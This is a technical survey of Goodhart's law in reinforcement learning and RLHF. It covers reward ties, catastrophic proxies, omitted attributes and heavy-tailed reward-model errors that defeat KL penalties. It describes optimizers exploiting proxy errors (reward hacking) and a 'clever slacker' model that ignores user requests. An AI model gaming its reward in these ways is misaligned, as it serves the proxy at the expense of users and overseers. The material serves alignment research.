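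When actions are tied, however, a tiny change in reward can cause a large change in behavior. Suppose actions A and B are both worth 1 and the agent always chooses A. If the developer adds 0.001 to the reward for B, the agent always chooses B instead. An agent that used to choose between the two at random goes from choosing B half the time to always choosing it. With ten tied actions, the same change raises the probability of choosing B from 10 percent to 100 percent.

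Xu proves that such a jump is possible wherever a finite number of actions tie for best. The proof raises the value of one tied action by ε and works backward to find a reward function that produces the new values. The new reward function never differs from the old one by more than (1 + γ)ε, so an arbitrarily small change in reward can cause the jump.

Developers can smooth out the jumps by rewarding randomness. *Entropy* measures how evenly a policy spreads its choices, and equals −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each action. If developers add entropy to the reward, multiplied by a *temperature* α, the best policy becomes a *softmax*, which chooses each action with probability proportional to e^(value/α). When the reward changes by at most ε, the share of probability that moves between actions is at most ε/(2α(1 − γ)).

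The drawback is that the agent sometimes chooses actions it rates as worse. Suppose it also has 1,000 poor actions, each worth 0.5, and makes only one choice, so future rewards don't matter.

| Temperature α | How often it picks B when it picks A or B, after B gains 0.001 | Chance of picking a poor action |
|---|---|---|
| No softmax | 100% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 73% | almost 0% |
| 0.01 | 52.5% | almost 0% |
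| 0.1 | 50.25% | 77% |

At a temperature of 0.1, each poor action is very unlikely, but there are so many that the agent usually picks a poor one. This matters for language models, which choose each piece of text from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. A temperature of 0.01 works well in this example because the real gap in quality, 0.5, is much larger than the 0.001 change in the reward. If the reward's errors were about as large as the real differences between actions, any temperature high enough to hide the errors would also hide those differences.

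The KL penalty that developers use in RLHF also breaks ties, in favor of whatever the starting model was already more likely to do.

### When a tie is harmful

Xu argues that ties are common in language because there are many good ways to continue a text, and that this helps explain why trained models can suddenly change their style. These jumps may be useful. For example, if a reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, long and short correct solutions tie, and a small penalty for length can make the model switch to short ones. Xu supports the theory with experiments that perturb rewards during training. But the theorems about jumps apply to perfectly optimized policies, and a model whose training stops earlier may change gradually. The theorems show that a tiny change to the reward could cause a sudden shift, but they don't establish that it caused any particular one.

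Whether a jump does harm depends on whether people are also indifferent between the tied options. If A and B are about equally good, switching between them does almost no harm. But suppose a user asks for an answer in a particular format, and the reward model gives 1 to any correct answer. The true reward is 1 for a correct answer that follows the request and 0.2 for one that ignores it. The reward model scores both the same, so training doesn't favor following the request, and any small change to the reward could make the trained model stop following it. Xu calls such a model a "clever slacker" and proves that a policy can be optimal for an incomplete reward but not for the complete one.

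The loss in this example is 0.8, but so is the reward model's error, because it gives 1 to an answer worth 0.2. Giving both answers 0.6 would lower the worst-case error to 0.4, which is the minimum for a loss of this size, because a loss of L on a single choice requires an error of at least L/2. The reward left out something the user cared about, and that was already a large error before the small change exposed it.

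Developers often train a model with several specialized reward models. Xu assumes the agent combines them with fixed weights that add up to one in each situation. If each reward model is within ε of the reward it should give, the combined reward is also within ε of what it should be. Combining them therefore doesn't increase the worst-case error, though it can create new ties.

### How wrong can the reward for a pit be?

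*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a teaching tool that lets students edit an agent's rewards and watch what it learns. The agent starts in one corner of a 5-by-5 grid and earns 10 points for reaching the opposite corner. It loses 0.1 points for each ordinary step. Two squares are walls, and two are pits, where the agent loses 10 points and the attempt ends. With a discount factor of 0.95, the best route to the goal takes eight steps and is worth 6.38 points, while the nearest pit is only four steps from the start.

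Suppose these are the true rewards, and a designer gives the agent a proxy that is wrong only about the pits. Jueng calculated that the best policy under this proxy goes to the goal unless the proxy's reward for a pit exceeds 7.774. The last column below follows from the same arithmetic.

| Reward for a pit in the proxy | Error | Where the proxy's best policy goes | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
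| −10 | 0 | Goal | 6.38 |
| 5 | 15 | Goal | 6.38 |
| 7.7 | 17.7 | Goal | 6.38 |
| 7.8 | 17.8 | Pit | −8.86 |
| 20 | 30 | Pit | −8.86 |

The loss jumps from zero to 15.2 points when the error grows from 17.7 to 17.8. Larger errors do no further damage because the agent is already heading for the pit.

With ε = 17.8 and γ = 0.95, the general limit is 712 points, which is far too high here because it allows for the agent running into the error at every step. Langlois's more detailed version matches the loss exactly. The proxy's value for the route to the goal is correct, and at the threshold its value for the route to the pit is too high by 17.774 × 0.95³ = 15.2 points, which is the entire loss.

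Real training can go wrong well before the threshold, because guarantees about the best policy don't cover an agent that fails to find it. When Jueng set the reward for a pit to 5, the agent learned to go to a pit in all ten training runs, even though the edited reward still favored the goal. The pit was closer, and falling into it ended each attempt before the agent could discover the goal. The agent settled for a route worth 4.0 on the proxy when 6.38 was available, though Jueng at first thought it was correctly exploiting a bad reward. Its true loss was again 15.2 points, of which 2.4 came from poor optimization and 12.9 from overrating the pit (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding).

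### Why the true reward falls in steps

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains these thresholds geometrically. It represents a policy by how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting less. These numbers, one for each pair of state and action, are the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. The policy's total reward is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the reward for taking that action in that state.

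The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces. Its corners are policies that always take the same action in the same state. The agent in Jueng's grid has 20 squares to move from and four moves in each, so there are at most 4^20 (about 1.1 trillion) corners. A weighted sum always reaches its highest value at a corner, although other points may tie with it. Changing the proxy tilts the direction in which the sum increases fastest. The same corner stays optimal until the tilt passes a critical angle, and then the best policy switches to another corner.

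Suppose a household robot can follow three daily routines, or any mixture of them. People value a unit of cleaning and a unit of cooking equally, but the proxy gives w points per unit of cleaning and 1 point per unit of cooking.

| Routine | Cleaning | Cooking | True total | Proxy total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly clean | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10w |
| Do both | 8 | 6 | 14 | 8w + 6 |
| Only cook | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

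The robot does both as long as w is between 0.5 and 3, so the designer can value cleaning at almost three times its true worth without losing anything. Just above 3, the robot only cleans, and the true total drops from 14 to 10.

At a threshold the two best corners have the same proxy total, so their true totals can differ by at most 2ε/(1 − γ), where ε is the proxy's worst-case error at that point. Thresholds close to the true reward can therefore cause only small drops. If people truly valued cleaning at 2.9, the robot would still switch at 3 and its behavior would change just as much as before, but people would lose only 0.2 out of 29.2. Likewise, if the pit were really worth 7.7 points to someone, they would lose about 0.06 when Jueng's agent began to prefer it.

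Conversely, a loss of L requires a worst-case error of at least L(1 − γ)/2. With γ = 0.99 and rewards that run from 0 to 1, losing 50 points on the scale from 0 to 100 means that the proxy is off by at least 0.25 somewhere.

### Small errors that repeat

An error that is small next to the largest rewards can still cause a large loss if it applies at every step. In Jueng's grid, a proxy could penalize pits correctly but give 0.51 points for each ordinary step instead of −0.1. An agent that wanders forever would collect 0.51/0.05 = 10.2 points, more than the 10 it would get for entering the goal, so it never enters. Its true total is −2 instead of 6.38.

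This error is only 0.61, about 3 percent of the distance between the worst and best rewards on the grid. The error about the pit had to reach 89 percent of that distance before it did any harm. The theorem still holds, since it allows a loss of up to 24.4 points, but that limit is not reassuring when the whole task is worth only 6.38 points.

The loss of 2 points out of 100 in the first example was small because people could gain up to one point at every step. In many tasks, most of the value comes from a single event, such as finishing a job or curing a patient. For the loss to stay small in these tasks, the proxy's total error over the whole task must be small compared with the value of that event. Severe harm therefore requires either a large error somewhere or small errors that add up while little of true value happens.

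### How optimization can raise the true reward and then lower it

The geometric picture also explains why overoptimization often begins with real improvement. Suppose training starts from a random policy inside the solid and moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, this movement raises the true reward too. When the path reaches a face of the solid, it has to turn and follow the face. The new direction still raises the proxy but may lower the true reward, and the same can happen at each later face.

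Karwowski and colleagues tested how often this happens in small simulated worlds, including grids, trees and randomly generated environments. They drew two random reward functions, used one as the true reward, and mixed the two in different proportions to make ten proxies. They optimized each proxy with increasing strength. The true reward ended below its peak in 19.3 percent of the experiments. Most of these drops were small compared with the largest ones, and proxies at a smaller angle to the true reward tended to cause smaller drops. Random rewards are a poor model of human values, so the 19.3 percent figure is weak evidence of how often a real reward model would fail.

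If developers know that the angle is at most θ, they can stop training before any true reward within that angle could begin to fall. This stopping rule prevented a drop in every experiment. But it also lost an average of 10 to 44 percent of the true reward, depending on the environment, because it protects against many possible true rewards, only one of which is real.

John Wentworth objected to a blog post that summarizes the work, also called *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. He argued that a proxy is safe if it approximates the true reward well everywhere, and that real failures happen because the approximation stops being accurate in new situations. In one of his examples, the British offered a reward for dead snakes, and the number of dead snakes may have been a good measure of success until the reward led people to farm snakes. In another, Soviet factories had to meet a target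 for the number of nails, so they made huge quantities of tiny, useless ones.

One of the researchers replied that their angle weights all states and actions equally, including ones that people rarely encounter. Two rewards may therefore look close in ordinary situations but be far apart by this measure. The snake bounty would then count as a bad proxy from the beginning. That is consistent with the theorem, but it is of little help to an official who has seen only ordinary snake hunting.

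### Why the guarantee rarely applies

Developers of reward models are in a similar position to that official. Training reduces the average error on the comparisons they have collected, but the limit of 2ε/(1 − γ) holds only if the error is small in every situation. In a comment on Langlois's post, the alignment researcher Abram Demski called such worst-case limits very unrealistic in many cases. He thought it more plausible that the average error would be low over something like the plans people might think of, with very large errors in a few cases where something bad scores well on the proxy. A system that maximizes the proxy may well choose one of those cases.

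Gleave and colleagues proved a version of the limit for average error, as a step toward their result about EPIC distance:

regret ≤ 2K × (average gap between the rewards) / (1 − γ)

As before, K measures how much more common a step can be under either reward's best policy than in the sample. Suppose an environment has 100 possible moves and the developer samples each equally often. An optimized policy might make the same move every time, so K can be as high as 100. If γ is 0.99 and the average error is 0.01, the formula gives an upper limit of 200 on the regret, on a scale that only goes up to 100. To guarantee a regret of at most 2, the developer would need an average error of at most 0.0001.

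Language models are much harder to cover because they have so many possible answers. The earlier reward model misjudges one answer in a million, so its average error is one millionth. An optimized policy could give that kind of answer every time, so K is a million. For a single answer, with no future steps, the limit on the loss is 2 × 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 2. This limit guarantees nothing, because rewards run from 0 to 1 and the loss can never exceed 1 anyway.

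Demski suggested that quantilizers would do better than maximizers. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1 percent of the starting model's answers can't make any answer more than 100 times as common as it was, so with the same reward model, its answers are overrated by at most 0.0001 on average. It limits the error by optimizing less, which means it also passes up truly exceptional answers.

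Langlois proposed instead looking for errors only where they matter. Developers would first fit a reward model to examples of human behavior with known true rewards, making sure it did not underrate what the humans did. They would then train an agent on it, lower the reward for whatever the agent does, add more human examples, and repeat. If the reward model eventually neither underrated the humans nor overrated the agent, the agent would do at least about as well as the humans. Langlois called the proposal very flawed and meant it only to illustrate the mathematics. One problem is that it lowers the reward for everything new the agent does, including better plans that no human has tried.

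## Proofs that a nearly correct specification can be ruinous

The limit of 2ε/(1 − γ) protects people only if developers can rule out large errors everywhere. If they can check only how often a proxy is right, a bad one may pass. Cross and colleagues, who devised the railroad junction with two trains, worked out how small a gap in the checking is enough for that to happen. They imagine developers who can guarantee that an agent's values pass some test of similarity to human values, and then let the agent optimize without limit. They call a proxy catastrophic if every possible optimizer, from every starting point, would eventually reduce human value to that of the worst state.

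### One misjudged state

Their simplest model has a finite list of states, each with a value from 0 to 1, where 1 is the best outcome anyone could imagine. The test is that the agent and the humans disagree about at most a share β of the states. If people rate no state as perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass exactly when

β ≥ 1 / (number of states)

A test that tolerates one misjudged state can accept a catastrophic proxy. For example, a proxy could match human values on every state except the worst, which it values at 1. Every other state scores below 1, so a strong enough optimizer ends up in that worst state.

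At the junction, where the best state is worth 0.9, this means overrating only the crash. The result changes if people consider some state perfect, for example if sending both trains straight is worth 1 instead of 0.9.

| State of the switches | Human value | Proxy with one error | Proxy with two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
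| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Under the proxy with one error, the crash ties with the best state. An optimizer that chooses between them at random crashes the trains half the time. That is a terrible way to run a railroad, but it doesn't meet the definition, because another optimizer might always send the trains straight. To guarantee a crash, the proxy must also underrate the perfect state. In general, if human values take at least three different levels, a catastrophic proxy has to misjudge every perfect state and at least one other:

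β ≥ (number of perfect states + 1) / (number of states)

A junction with 20 switches has 1,048,576 possible settings. If none is perfect, a single error can make a proxy catastrophic, and an inspector who checks 10,000 settings at random has less than a 1 percent chance of finding it. But if 100,000 settings are perfect, a catastrophic proxy must be wrong about 100,001 settings, or 9.5 percent, and the inspector would notice almost immediately. A proxy that overrates only the worst setting would tie it with the 100,000 perfect ones, and an optimizer that picks among them at random would almost never choose it. Catastrophe therefore takes many more errors when many different outcomes fully satisfy the intended values.

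The definition also allows unlimited optimization. Suppose the proxy gives the worst of the 1,048,576 settings a score of 1 and correctly gives all the others 0.9. The exponential optimizer described earlier would choose the worst setting 2 percent of the time at k = 100, about 50 percent at k = 139 and 99.8 percent at k = 200. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 1 percent of settings would choose it about once in 10,500 tries. Cross and colleagues recommend designs like quantilizers for this reason.

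### A spike that average agreement can't rule out

In the second model, n numbers between 0 and 1 describe the world, such as the positions of atoms in a box. Human and agent values both change continuously from state to state and cover the whole range from 0 to 1. Developers choose a distribution of states to sample from, and the proxy passes if it is wrong by more than a tolerance α in less than a share β of the sample. Cross and colleagues proved that a catastrophic proxy can always pass, whatever the human values are and however small α and β are.

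The proof works by construction. Take a world described by one number, x, and suppose that its value to people is simply x, so the worst state is x = 0. The developers sample evenly, with α = 0.01 and β = 0.001. The proxy starts as a copy of the human values, with three changes:

1. Raise all values below 0.005 to 0.005 and lower all values above 0.995 to 0.995. These changes are within the tolerance.
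2. Add a spike that reaches 1 at x = 0 and disappears by x = 0.0003.
3. Add a dip that reaches 0 at x = 0.5 and extends 0.0003 to each side, because the model requires values to cover the whole range.

The proxy is now wrong by more than the tolerance in at most 0.0009 of the world, so it passes, but it assigns its highest score to the worst state.

If the developers always test the worst state, x = 0, no proxy that passes can be fully catastrophic, but a proxy with a spike right beside that point can still bring human value arbitrarily close to zero.

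The spike is so steep that the proxy's score falls by almost 1 over a distance of 0.0003, while human value changes by only 0.0003. A training method that prevented such abrupt changes would rule out this proxy. But it would offer less protection in a world with many dimensions, where even a broad bump takes up very little space. A bump one tenth as wide as the world in every direction covers at most 10 percent of a world with one dimension, 1 percent of a world with two, and one part in 10 billion of a world with ten.

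### Leaving something out

Nobody expects training to produce exactly these proxies. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies a more familiar mistake, in which the proxy omits some of the things people value. In its model, the world is a list of attributes. People want more of every attribute, but the proxy rewards increases in only some of them. Every attribute uses resources, and the total used must stay within a limit. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level.

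Their first theorem is that if the system settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits ends up at its lowest level. If one were above that level, the system could reduce it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes, and get a higher score.

Their example is a system that recommends videos or posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy. Suppose the site starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, no attribute can fall below zero, and the system shifts resources evenly.

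| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best point | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 6.5 | 2.8 | 13 | 18.6 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimization helps at first because the site has too little of what the proxy measures. Past the best point, each gain in revenue or engagement is worth less than the diversity and well-being lost to get it. Even so, the final value is only 12 percent below the starting value, which is far from ruinous.

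Their second theorem gives two conditions under which the true value falls as low as you like. One, *compactness*, means roughly that if you push the world far enough in any direction, the result either requires more resources than are available or is bad. Diminishing returns can ensure this. The other is that some omitted attribute can fall low enough.

For example, suppose people care about x and y, and the true value is −2^(−x) − 2^(−y), which is close to zero when both are plentiful. The budget is x + y ≤ 10, and the proxy measures only x. If y can't fall below 0, the system ends at x = 10 and a true value of about −1. If y can fall to −3, the true value ends at about −8, and if y can fall to −10, it ends at about −1,024. The proxy is the same in all three cases, but the damage depends on how far the omitted attribute can fall and how much people suffer as it does.

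### Changing the proxy along the way

The recommendation system would have done well if someone had changed its goal at the best point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell base a method on this, using an attribute's *sensitivity*, the true value gained per unit of resources spent on it. In the example, sensitivity is 1/(2 × level). At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the proxy includes the attributes that add the most true value per unit of resources. When all four reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and optimizing the proxy further no longer increases true value.

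They prove that if the proxy includes the most sensitive attributes, and the system doesn't waste resources, then raising the proxy also raises the true value, as long as the world stays near its current state. People can therefore keep replacing the proxy as conditions change, but only if the system changes the world slowly enough for them to react and doesn't stop them from intervening. If the system also leaves the omitted attributes untouched, and each new proxy includes the most and least sensitive attributes, the process converges on the best possible state.

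The assumption about waste is essential, because a wasteful system might destroy a huge amount of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone could react. The best policy against the worst such system is to switch it off immediately.

One referee objected in the published NeurIPS reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) that finding the most sensitive attributes requires knowing the true value function, and anyone who knew it could give it to the system. The same referee warned that keeping omitted attributes unchanged can do harm. If the proxy omits the height of a growing tree, for example, the system would have to keep cutting the tree back.

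The first objection is strong, but it overstates what people need to know. A site's managers may be able to tell that the community is becoming miserable, and that this now matters more than revenue, even if they can't write down everything they value. But they do need to notice in time, and the theorem doesn't help with a loss they can't detect.

### How far the result extends

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026), agrees that optimizing a proxy tends to end badly but thinks compactness is the wrong explanation. Suppose the true value is happiness plus beauty, neither can fall below zero, and the budget is 2^happiness + 2^beauty ≤ 20. A system that maximizes happiness alone ends with 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. The true value falls from 6 to 4.25 if the system started with 3 units of each, but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it started with 2 of each. Compactness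 holds in both cases, so it doesn't determine whether people end up worse off than they began.

Compactness also excludes any true value function that has a lowest possible value. If outcomes are worth between 0 and 1, the theorem doesn't apply, although a system that maximizes happiness would still sacrifice all the beauty. The second theorem's unlimited losses therefore depend on a value scale with no lower limit. Neth finds this requirement implausible, since proxies can clearly fail even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

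Neth proposes a condition called *Actual Balance* instead. It holds if some attribute omitted from the proxy is currently above its lowest level, and every feasible state with that attribute at its lowest level is worse than the present. Together with the first theorem, this condition implies that a system that settles on the proxy's best state leaves people worse off than they are now. For example, a university department might judge its research by the number of papers it publishes. If no number of papers could make up for work with no significance, maximizing the count will eventually leave the department worse off.

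This condition assumes much of what it sets out to explain, because we already know that the omitted attributes will fall to their lowest levels, and Actual Balance adds that this would be worse than today. Still, people can check it for a particular proxy by asking whether they would accept completely losing what the proxy omits in return for more of what it includes. Most people would refuse to give up consciousness on any terms, so a proxy that omits it is ruinous if a system optimizes it hard enough. But neither Neth's condition nor the original theorems show how soon the harm would begin, because they describe only where optimization ends.

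The bigger limitation is that a proxy may be wrong without omitting anything. It might include every attribute but use a simpler formula, such as giving them all equal weight because nobody knows the right weights. It might also measure something merely correlated with what people want. Neth shows that the first theorem covers some correlated proxies, because its proof doesn't require people to value what the proxy measures. But if a proxy includes every attribute, there is no omitted attribute for the system to sacrifice.

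### Everything included, at the wrong exchange rates

Cross and colleagues consider this case in their third model. The agent's proxy increases with every attribute that people want more of, but it may trade one attribute for another at different rates than people would. A strong optimizer with such a proxy ends up on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states where no attribute can be increased without reducing another. They proved that for any point on the frontier, some proxy of this kind ranks that point above every other possible state. The worst such proxy therefore lowers human value to that of the worst point on the frontier, but no further.

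In their example, an agent runs a restaurant and cares about how many meals it serves and how satisfied the customers are. If it buys cheaper ingredients, it can serve more meals, but customers enjoy them less. At one extreme of this tradeoff, it serves as many meals as possible and satisfaction is at its lowest.

To see how wrong the exchange rate has to be, suppose the agent can serve m hundred meals with satisfaction s, as long as m² + s² ≤ 100. People care equally about meals and satisfaction, but the proxy gives satisfaction the wrong weight. The last two columns show what share of the best possible value remains, depending on whether that value is the sum or the product of the two attributes.

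| Proxy's weight on satisfaction (correct weight: 1) | Meals (hundreds) | Satisfaction | Value left if people add | Value left if people multiply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 7.4 | 6.7 | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| 0.5 | 8.9 | 4.5 | 95% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 77% | 20% |
| 0.01 | 10.0 | 0.1 | 71% | 2% |

A 10 percent error in the weight loses less than 1 percent of the value. Nearly all of the value is lost only if the proxy gives satisfaction about a hundredth of its true weight and people care about balance as well as the total. Such a proxy is not nearly correct in the ordinary sense. It counts as similar to human values in this model only because similarity depends on which attributes the agent cares about, not how much it cares about each.

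The shape of the frontier matters too. Suppose the limit is m + s ≤ 10 and people multiply the two attributes. The best choice is 5 of each, worth 25. A proxy that adds them, with a weight of 0.99 on satisfaction, chooses 10 of meals and none of satisfaction, which is worth nothing. The weight is almost exactly right, but the formula is wrong because adding ignores people's wish for balance. This is the kind of simplified proxy that Neth had in mind. (It falls slightly outside the theorem, which assumes that more of an attribute always helps. When satisfaction is zero, an extra meal adds nothing to the product.)

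Under the theorem's assumptions, the restaurant can't reach the worst state, because closing down would be worse than anything on the frontier. A fully catastrophic result requires a frontier point that can't be made worse in one respect without being made better in another. Cross and colleagues give a diamond-shaped example and call such shapes unnatural. They also consider the opposite extreme unnatural, where every attribute could reach its highest level at once, so the frontier would be a single point and wrong exchange rates would do no harm.

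### From possible to probable

These theorems prove that ruinous proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues call the spike "not particularly natural" and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to serve people well. Still, because ruinous proxies exist, no test of average agreement, however strict, can guarantee that a proxy is safe for unlimited optimization. A developer deciding whether to release a system also needs to know how often training produces ruinous proxies.

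The answer can depend heavily on what kind of error is assumed. In the original junction, the best state is worth 0.9. Suppose training misjudges exactly one of the four states, with each equally likely. If the wrong value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, a strong optimizer has a 2.5 percent chance of crashing the trains, because the error must affect the crash and raise its value above 0.9. If errors instead reverse a state's value, so that 0.2 becomes 0.8, the chance is 25 percent. If no error is larger than 0.5, the chance is zero.

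Simplicity is a natural basis for choosing among such assumptions. Cross and colleagues cite evidence that machine-learning models tend to learn simple functions. A *simplicity prior* formalizes this by giving each function a probability of roughly 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A spike takes extra instructions to describe, and if these add 30 bits, the function with the spike is about a billion times less likely than the same function without it.

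That comparison understates the risk, because there are many possible spikes. If 20 of the 30 bits describe where the spike is, there are about a million such functions, and together they are only about a thousand times less likely than the function without a spike. Most of these spikes would not be at the worst state, but they could still lead a strong optimizer to a nearly worthless one. A spike at the worst state can also have a short description, because a program that already contains human values can pick out that state as "the state people like least".

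A preference for simplicity makes spikes less likely, but it may make other bad proxies more likely. Human values probably take a long program to describe, and a shorter program might agree with them in every test while leaving out an attribute or giving all attributes equal weight. Zhuang, Hadfield-Menell and Neth worry about such omissions and crude formulas.

The most basic difficulty is that the length of a program depends on the language. Theorists define it using a *universal Turing machine*, an idealized computer that can run any program. We can modify an ordinary machine so that it outputs a particular catastrophic proxy if the first ten bits of a program include a 1, and runs the rest of the program as usual if they are all zeros. The new machine can still compute everything the old one could, using programs that are ten bits longer. But a program made of random bits now produces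 the catastrophic proxy at least 99.9 percent of the time. If we use a harmless proxy instead, a random program is almost certain to be safe.

The choice of universal machine matters less when the goal is prediction. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that changing the machine changes the length of the shortest program for a sequence by at most a constant. The number of mistakes in predicting a computable sequence also changes by only a constant, because the data eventually outweigh a bad starting assumption. An agent that acts has no such guarantee. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes a "dogmatic" prior for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. Under this prior, AIXI follows a policy chosen in advance unless its expected rewards fall close to zero, so it may never explore enough to discover that its assumptions are wrong.

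Those results concern an agent's beliefs about the world, not its values, but testing a proxy involves a similar problem. Ordinary tests provide no data about a spike they don't reach. More tests of the same kind rule out wider spikes but not thinner ones, so the estimated risk still depends on the prior probability of thin spikes. Choosing a "natural" machine doesn't remove this dependence on the prior. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out, judging one machine by how easily another can simulate it only moves the choice to the second machine.

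The modified machine is contrived, and no neural network is built that way. Each combination of network, data and training method has definite tendencies, which researchers can study. The argument shows only that a general preference for simplicity isn't enough to estimate the risk. But image classifiers classify some noise as faces even though nobody built that flaw into them, which is some reason not to dismiss spikes altogether. Marklund and colleagues approach the odds differently by asking how many bits of information a proxy carries about the true reward.

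## How error tails and missing information set the odds of catastrophe

A spike at the worst state is only one shape that a proxy's errors might take. To estimate how likely trouble is, theorists often treat the errors as random and write

proxy reward = true reward + error

Suppose both terms follow bell-shaped normal distributions with an average of zero. Suppose also that the error is independent of the true reward, so good and bad answers are equally likely to get lucky. The expected true reward of an answer is then its score multiplied by

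Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error))

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If the two variances are equal, the fraction is one half. An answer that scores 4 has an expected true reward of 2, and the other 2 points are luck.

Selecting answers with high proxy scores still raises the average true reward. If the true reward and the noise both have variance 1, the best of 1,000 answers by this proxy has an average true reward of 2.3, compared with 3.2 for a perfect proxy. With a million answers, the figures are 3.4 and 4.9. The noise removes 29 percent of the gain regardless of the number of answers, but selecting from more answers never lowers the average true reward.

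### When the highest scores are mostly error

That reassuring result depends on how quickly large errors become rare, which is described by the *tails* of the error's distribution. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Financial returns are an example.

Suppose half of a model's answers are good, with a true reward of 1, and half are bad, with a true reward of 0. The table shows the chance that an answer is good, given its score, for three error distributions with the same average and a standard deviation of 1. The Laplace distribution has exponential tails. The heavy-tailed one is a rescaled Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

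| Score | Normal error | Laplace error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 82% | 80% | 86% |
| 5 | 99% | 80% | 70% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 80% | 60% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 80% | 51% |

A good answer scores 100 if its error is 99, and a bad answer scores 100 if its error is 100. If errors are normally distributed, an error of 99 is more than 10^43 times as likely as an error of 100, so an answer that scores 100 is almost certainly good. If errors are heavy-tailed, an error of 99 is only 4 percent more likely, so the score is almost no help in telling a good answer from a bad one.

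Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a general version for cases where the true reward has an upper limit and the errors are independent. As n grows in best-of-n, the true reward of the chosen answer approaches the best possible value if the errors are normal and levels off below it if they are Laplace. If the errors have heavy tails, as in Student's t-distribution, the true reward falls back to the average for a randomly chosen answer.

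Among the top-scoring answers, a higher score can be a bad sign. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) explain this in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* using errors that follow a power law. The higher the threshold such errors have to pass, the further they tend to overshoot it. Suppose an answer's score is its true reward, between 0 and 1, plus an error whose density falls as 1/x^5, and we keep only answers that score above 10. A worthless answer needs an error above 10 to be kept, while a perfect one needs an error above only 9. As a result, the worthless answers we keep score 13.3 on average, and the perfect ones score 13.

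They call Goodhart's law *weak* when further selection on the proxy becomes useless, and *strong* when proxy and true reward become negatively related among the top-scoring answers. For thick-tailed errors, they suggest a rough limit on how selective to be. If the correlation between proxy and true reward is 0.9, keeping fewer than about half the answers may be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14 percent, and selecting the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of 0.99995. The danger disappears if the true reward has sufficiently heavier tails than the error, because most of the highest-scoring answers are then truly exceptional.

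### Why a KL penalty does not prevent this

Developers use a KL penalty in RLHF to keep a model close to its starting point, where the reward model is fairly accurate. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this penalty fails if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A policy can then behave almost exactly like the starting model while occasionally giving an answer that the reward model scores with an enormous error.

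Suppose that the chance of an error above t is 1/t³ under the starting model, and that the new policy raises this chance to 10/t but changes nothing else.

| Threshold t | Chance of a larger error, starting model | Chance, new policy | Gain in average proxy reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | about 15 | 0.15 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^18 | 1 in 100,000 | about 15 | 0.0003 |

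The gain stays the same while the KL divergence shrinks toward zero, so even a severe penalty can't rule out such policies. When the errors are light-tailed, however, a limit on KL divergence also limits how much a policy can gain from them. For example, if the errors were normal with a standard deviation of 1, raising their average by 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 112. Kwa and colleagues show that if light-tailed errors are also independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper limit, loosening the penalty raises the true reward without limit.

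The policies in the table have the same average true reward as the starting model, because the answers they favor are no better or worse than any others. "Catastrophic" in the title means only that training failed to improve average true reward. A company with this result would have wasted the money it spent on training, but its users would be no worse off than with the starting model. If the starting model was already useful, its performance is above the baseline value, which is the value if nobody deploys an AI.

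The theorem also doesn't show that training would find such a policy. Reinforcement learning improves a model by trying answers, so it is very unlikely to find one that the starting model gives once in 10^18 tries. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed penalty, the proxy reward and the KL divergence would more likely both grow, so the true reward might still rise. They are more worried about training that holds KL divergence at a set level. Making good answers more common adds to the divergence, but making a rare error more extreme may add very little.

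Limiting the reward would remove the heavy tail, but it can introduce a new error. If developers cap the profits that a stock-trading agent can count, it has no reason to care about rare, huge gains and losses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, change the penalty instead. They use *Rényi divergence*, which is more sensitive than KL divergence to answers that have become vastly more common. In its second-order version, the divergence is

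log Σ P(x)² / Q(x)

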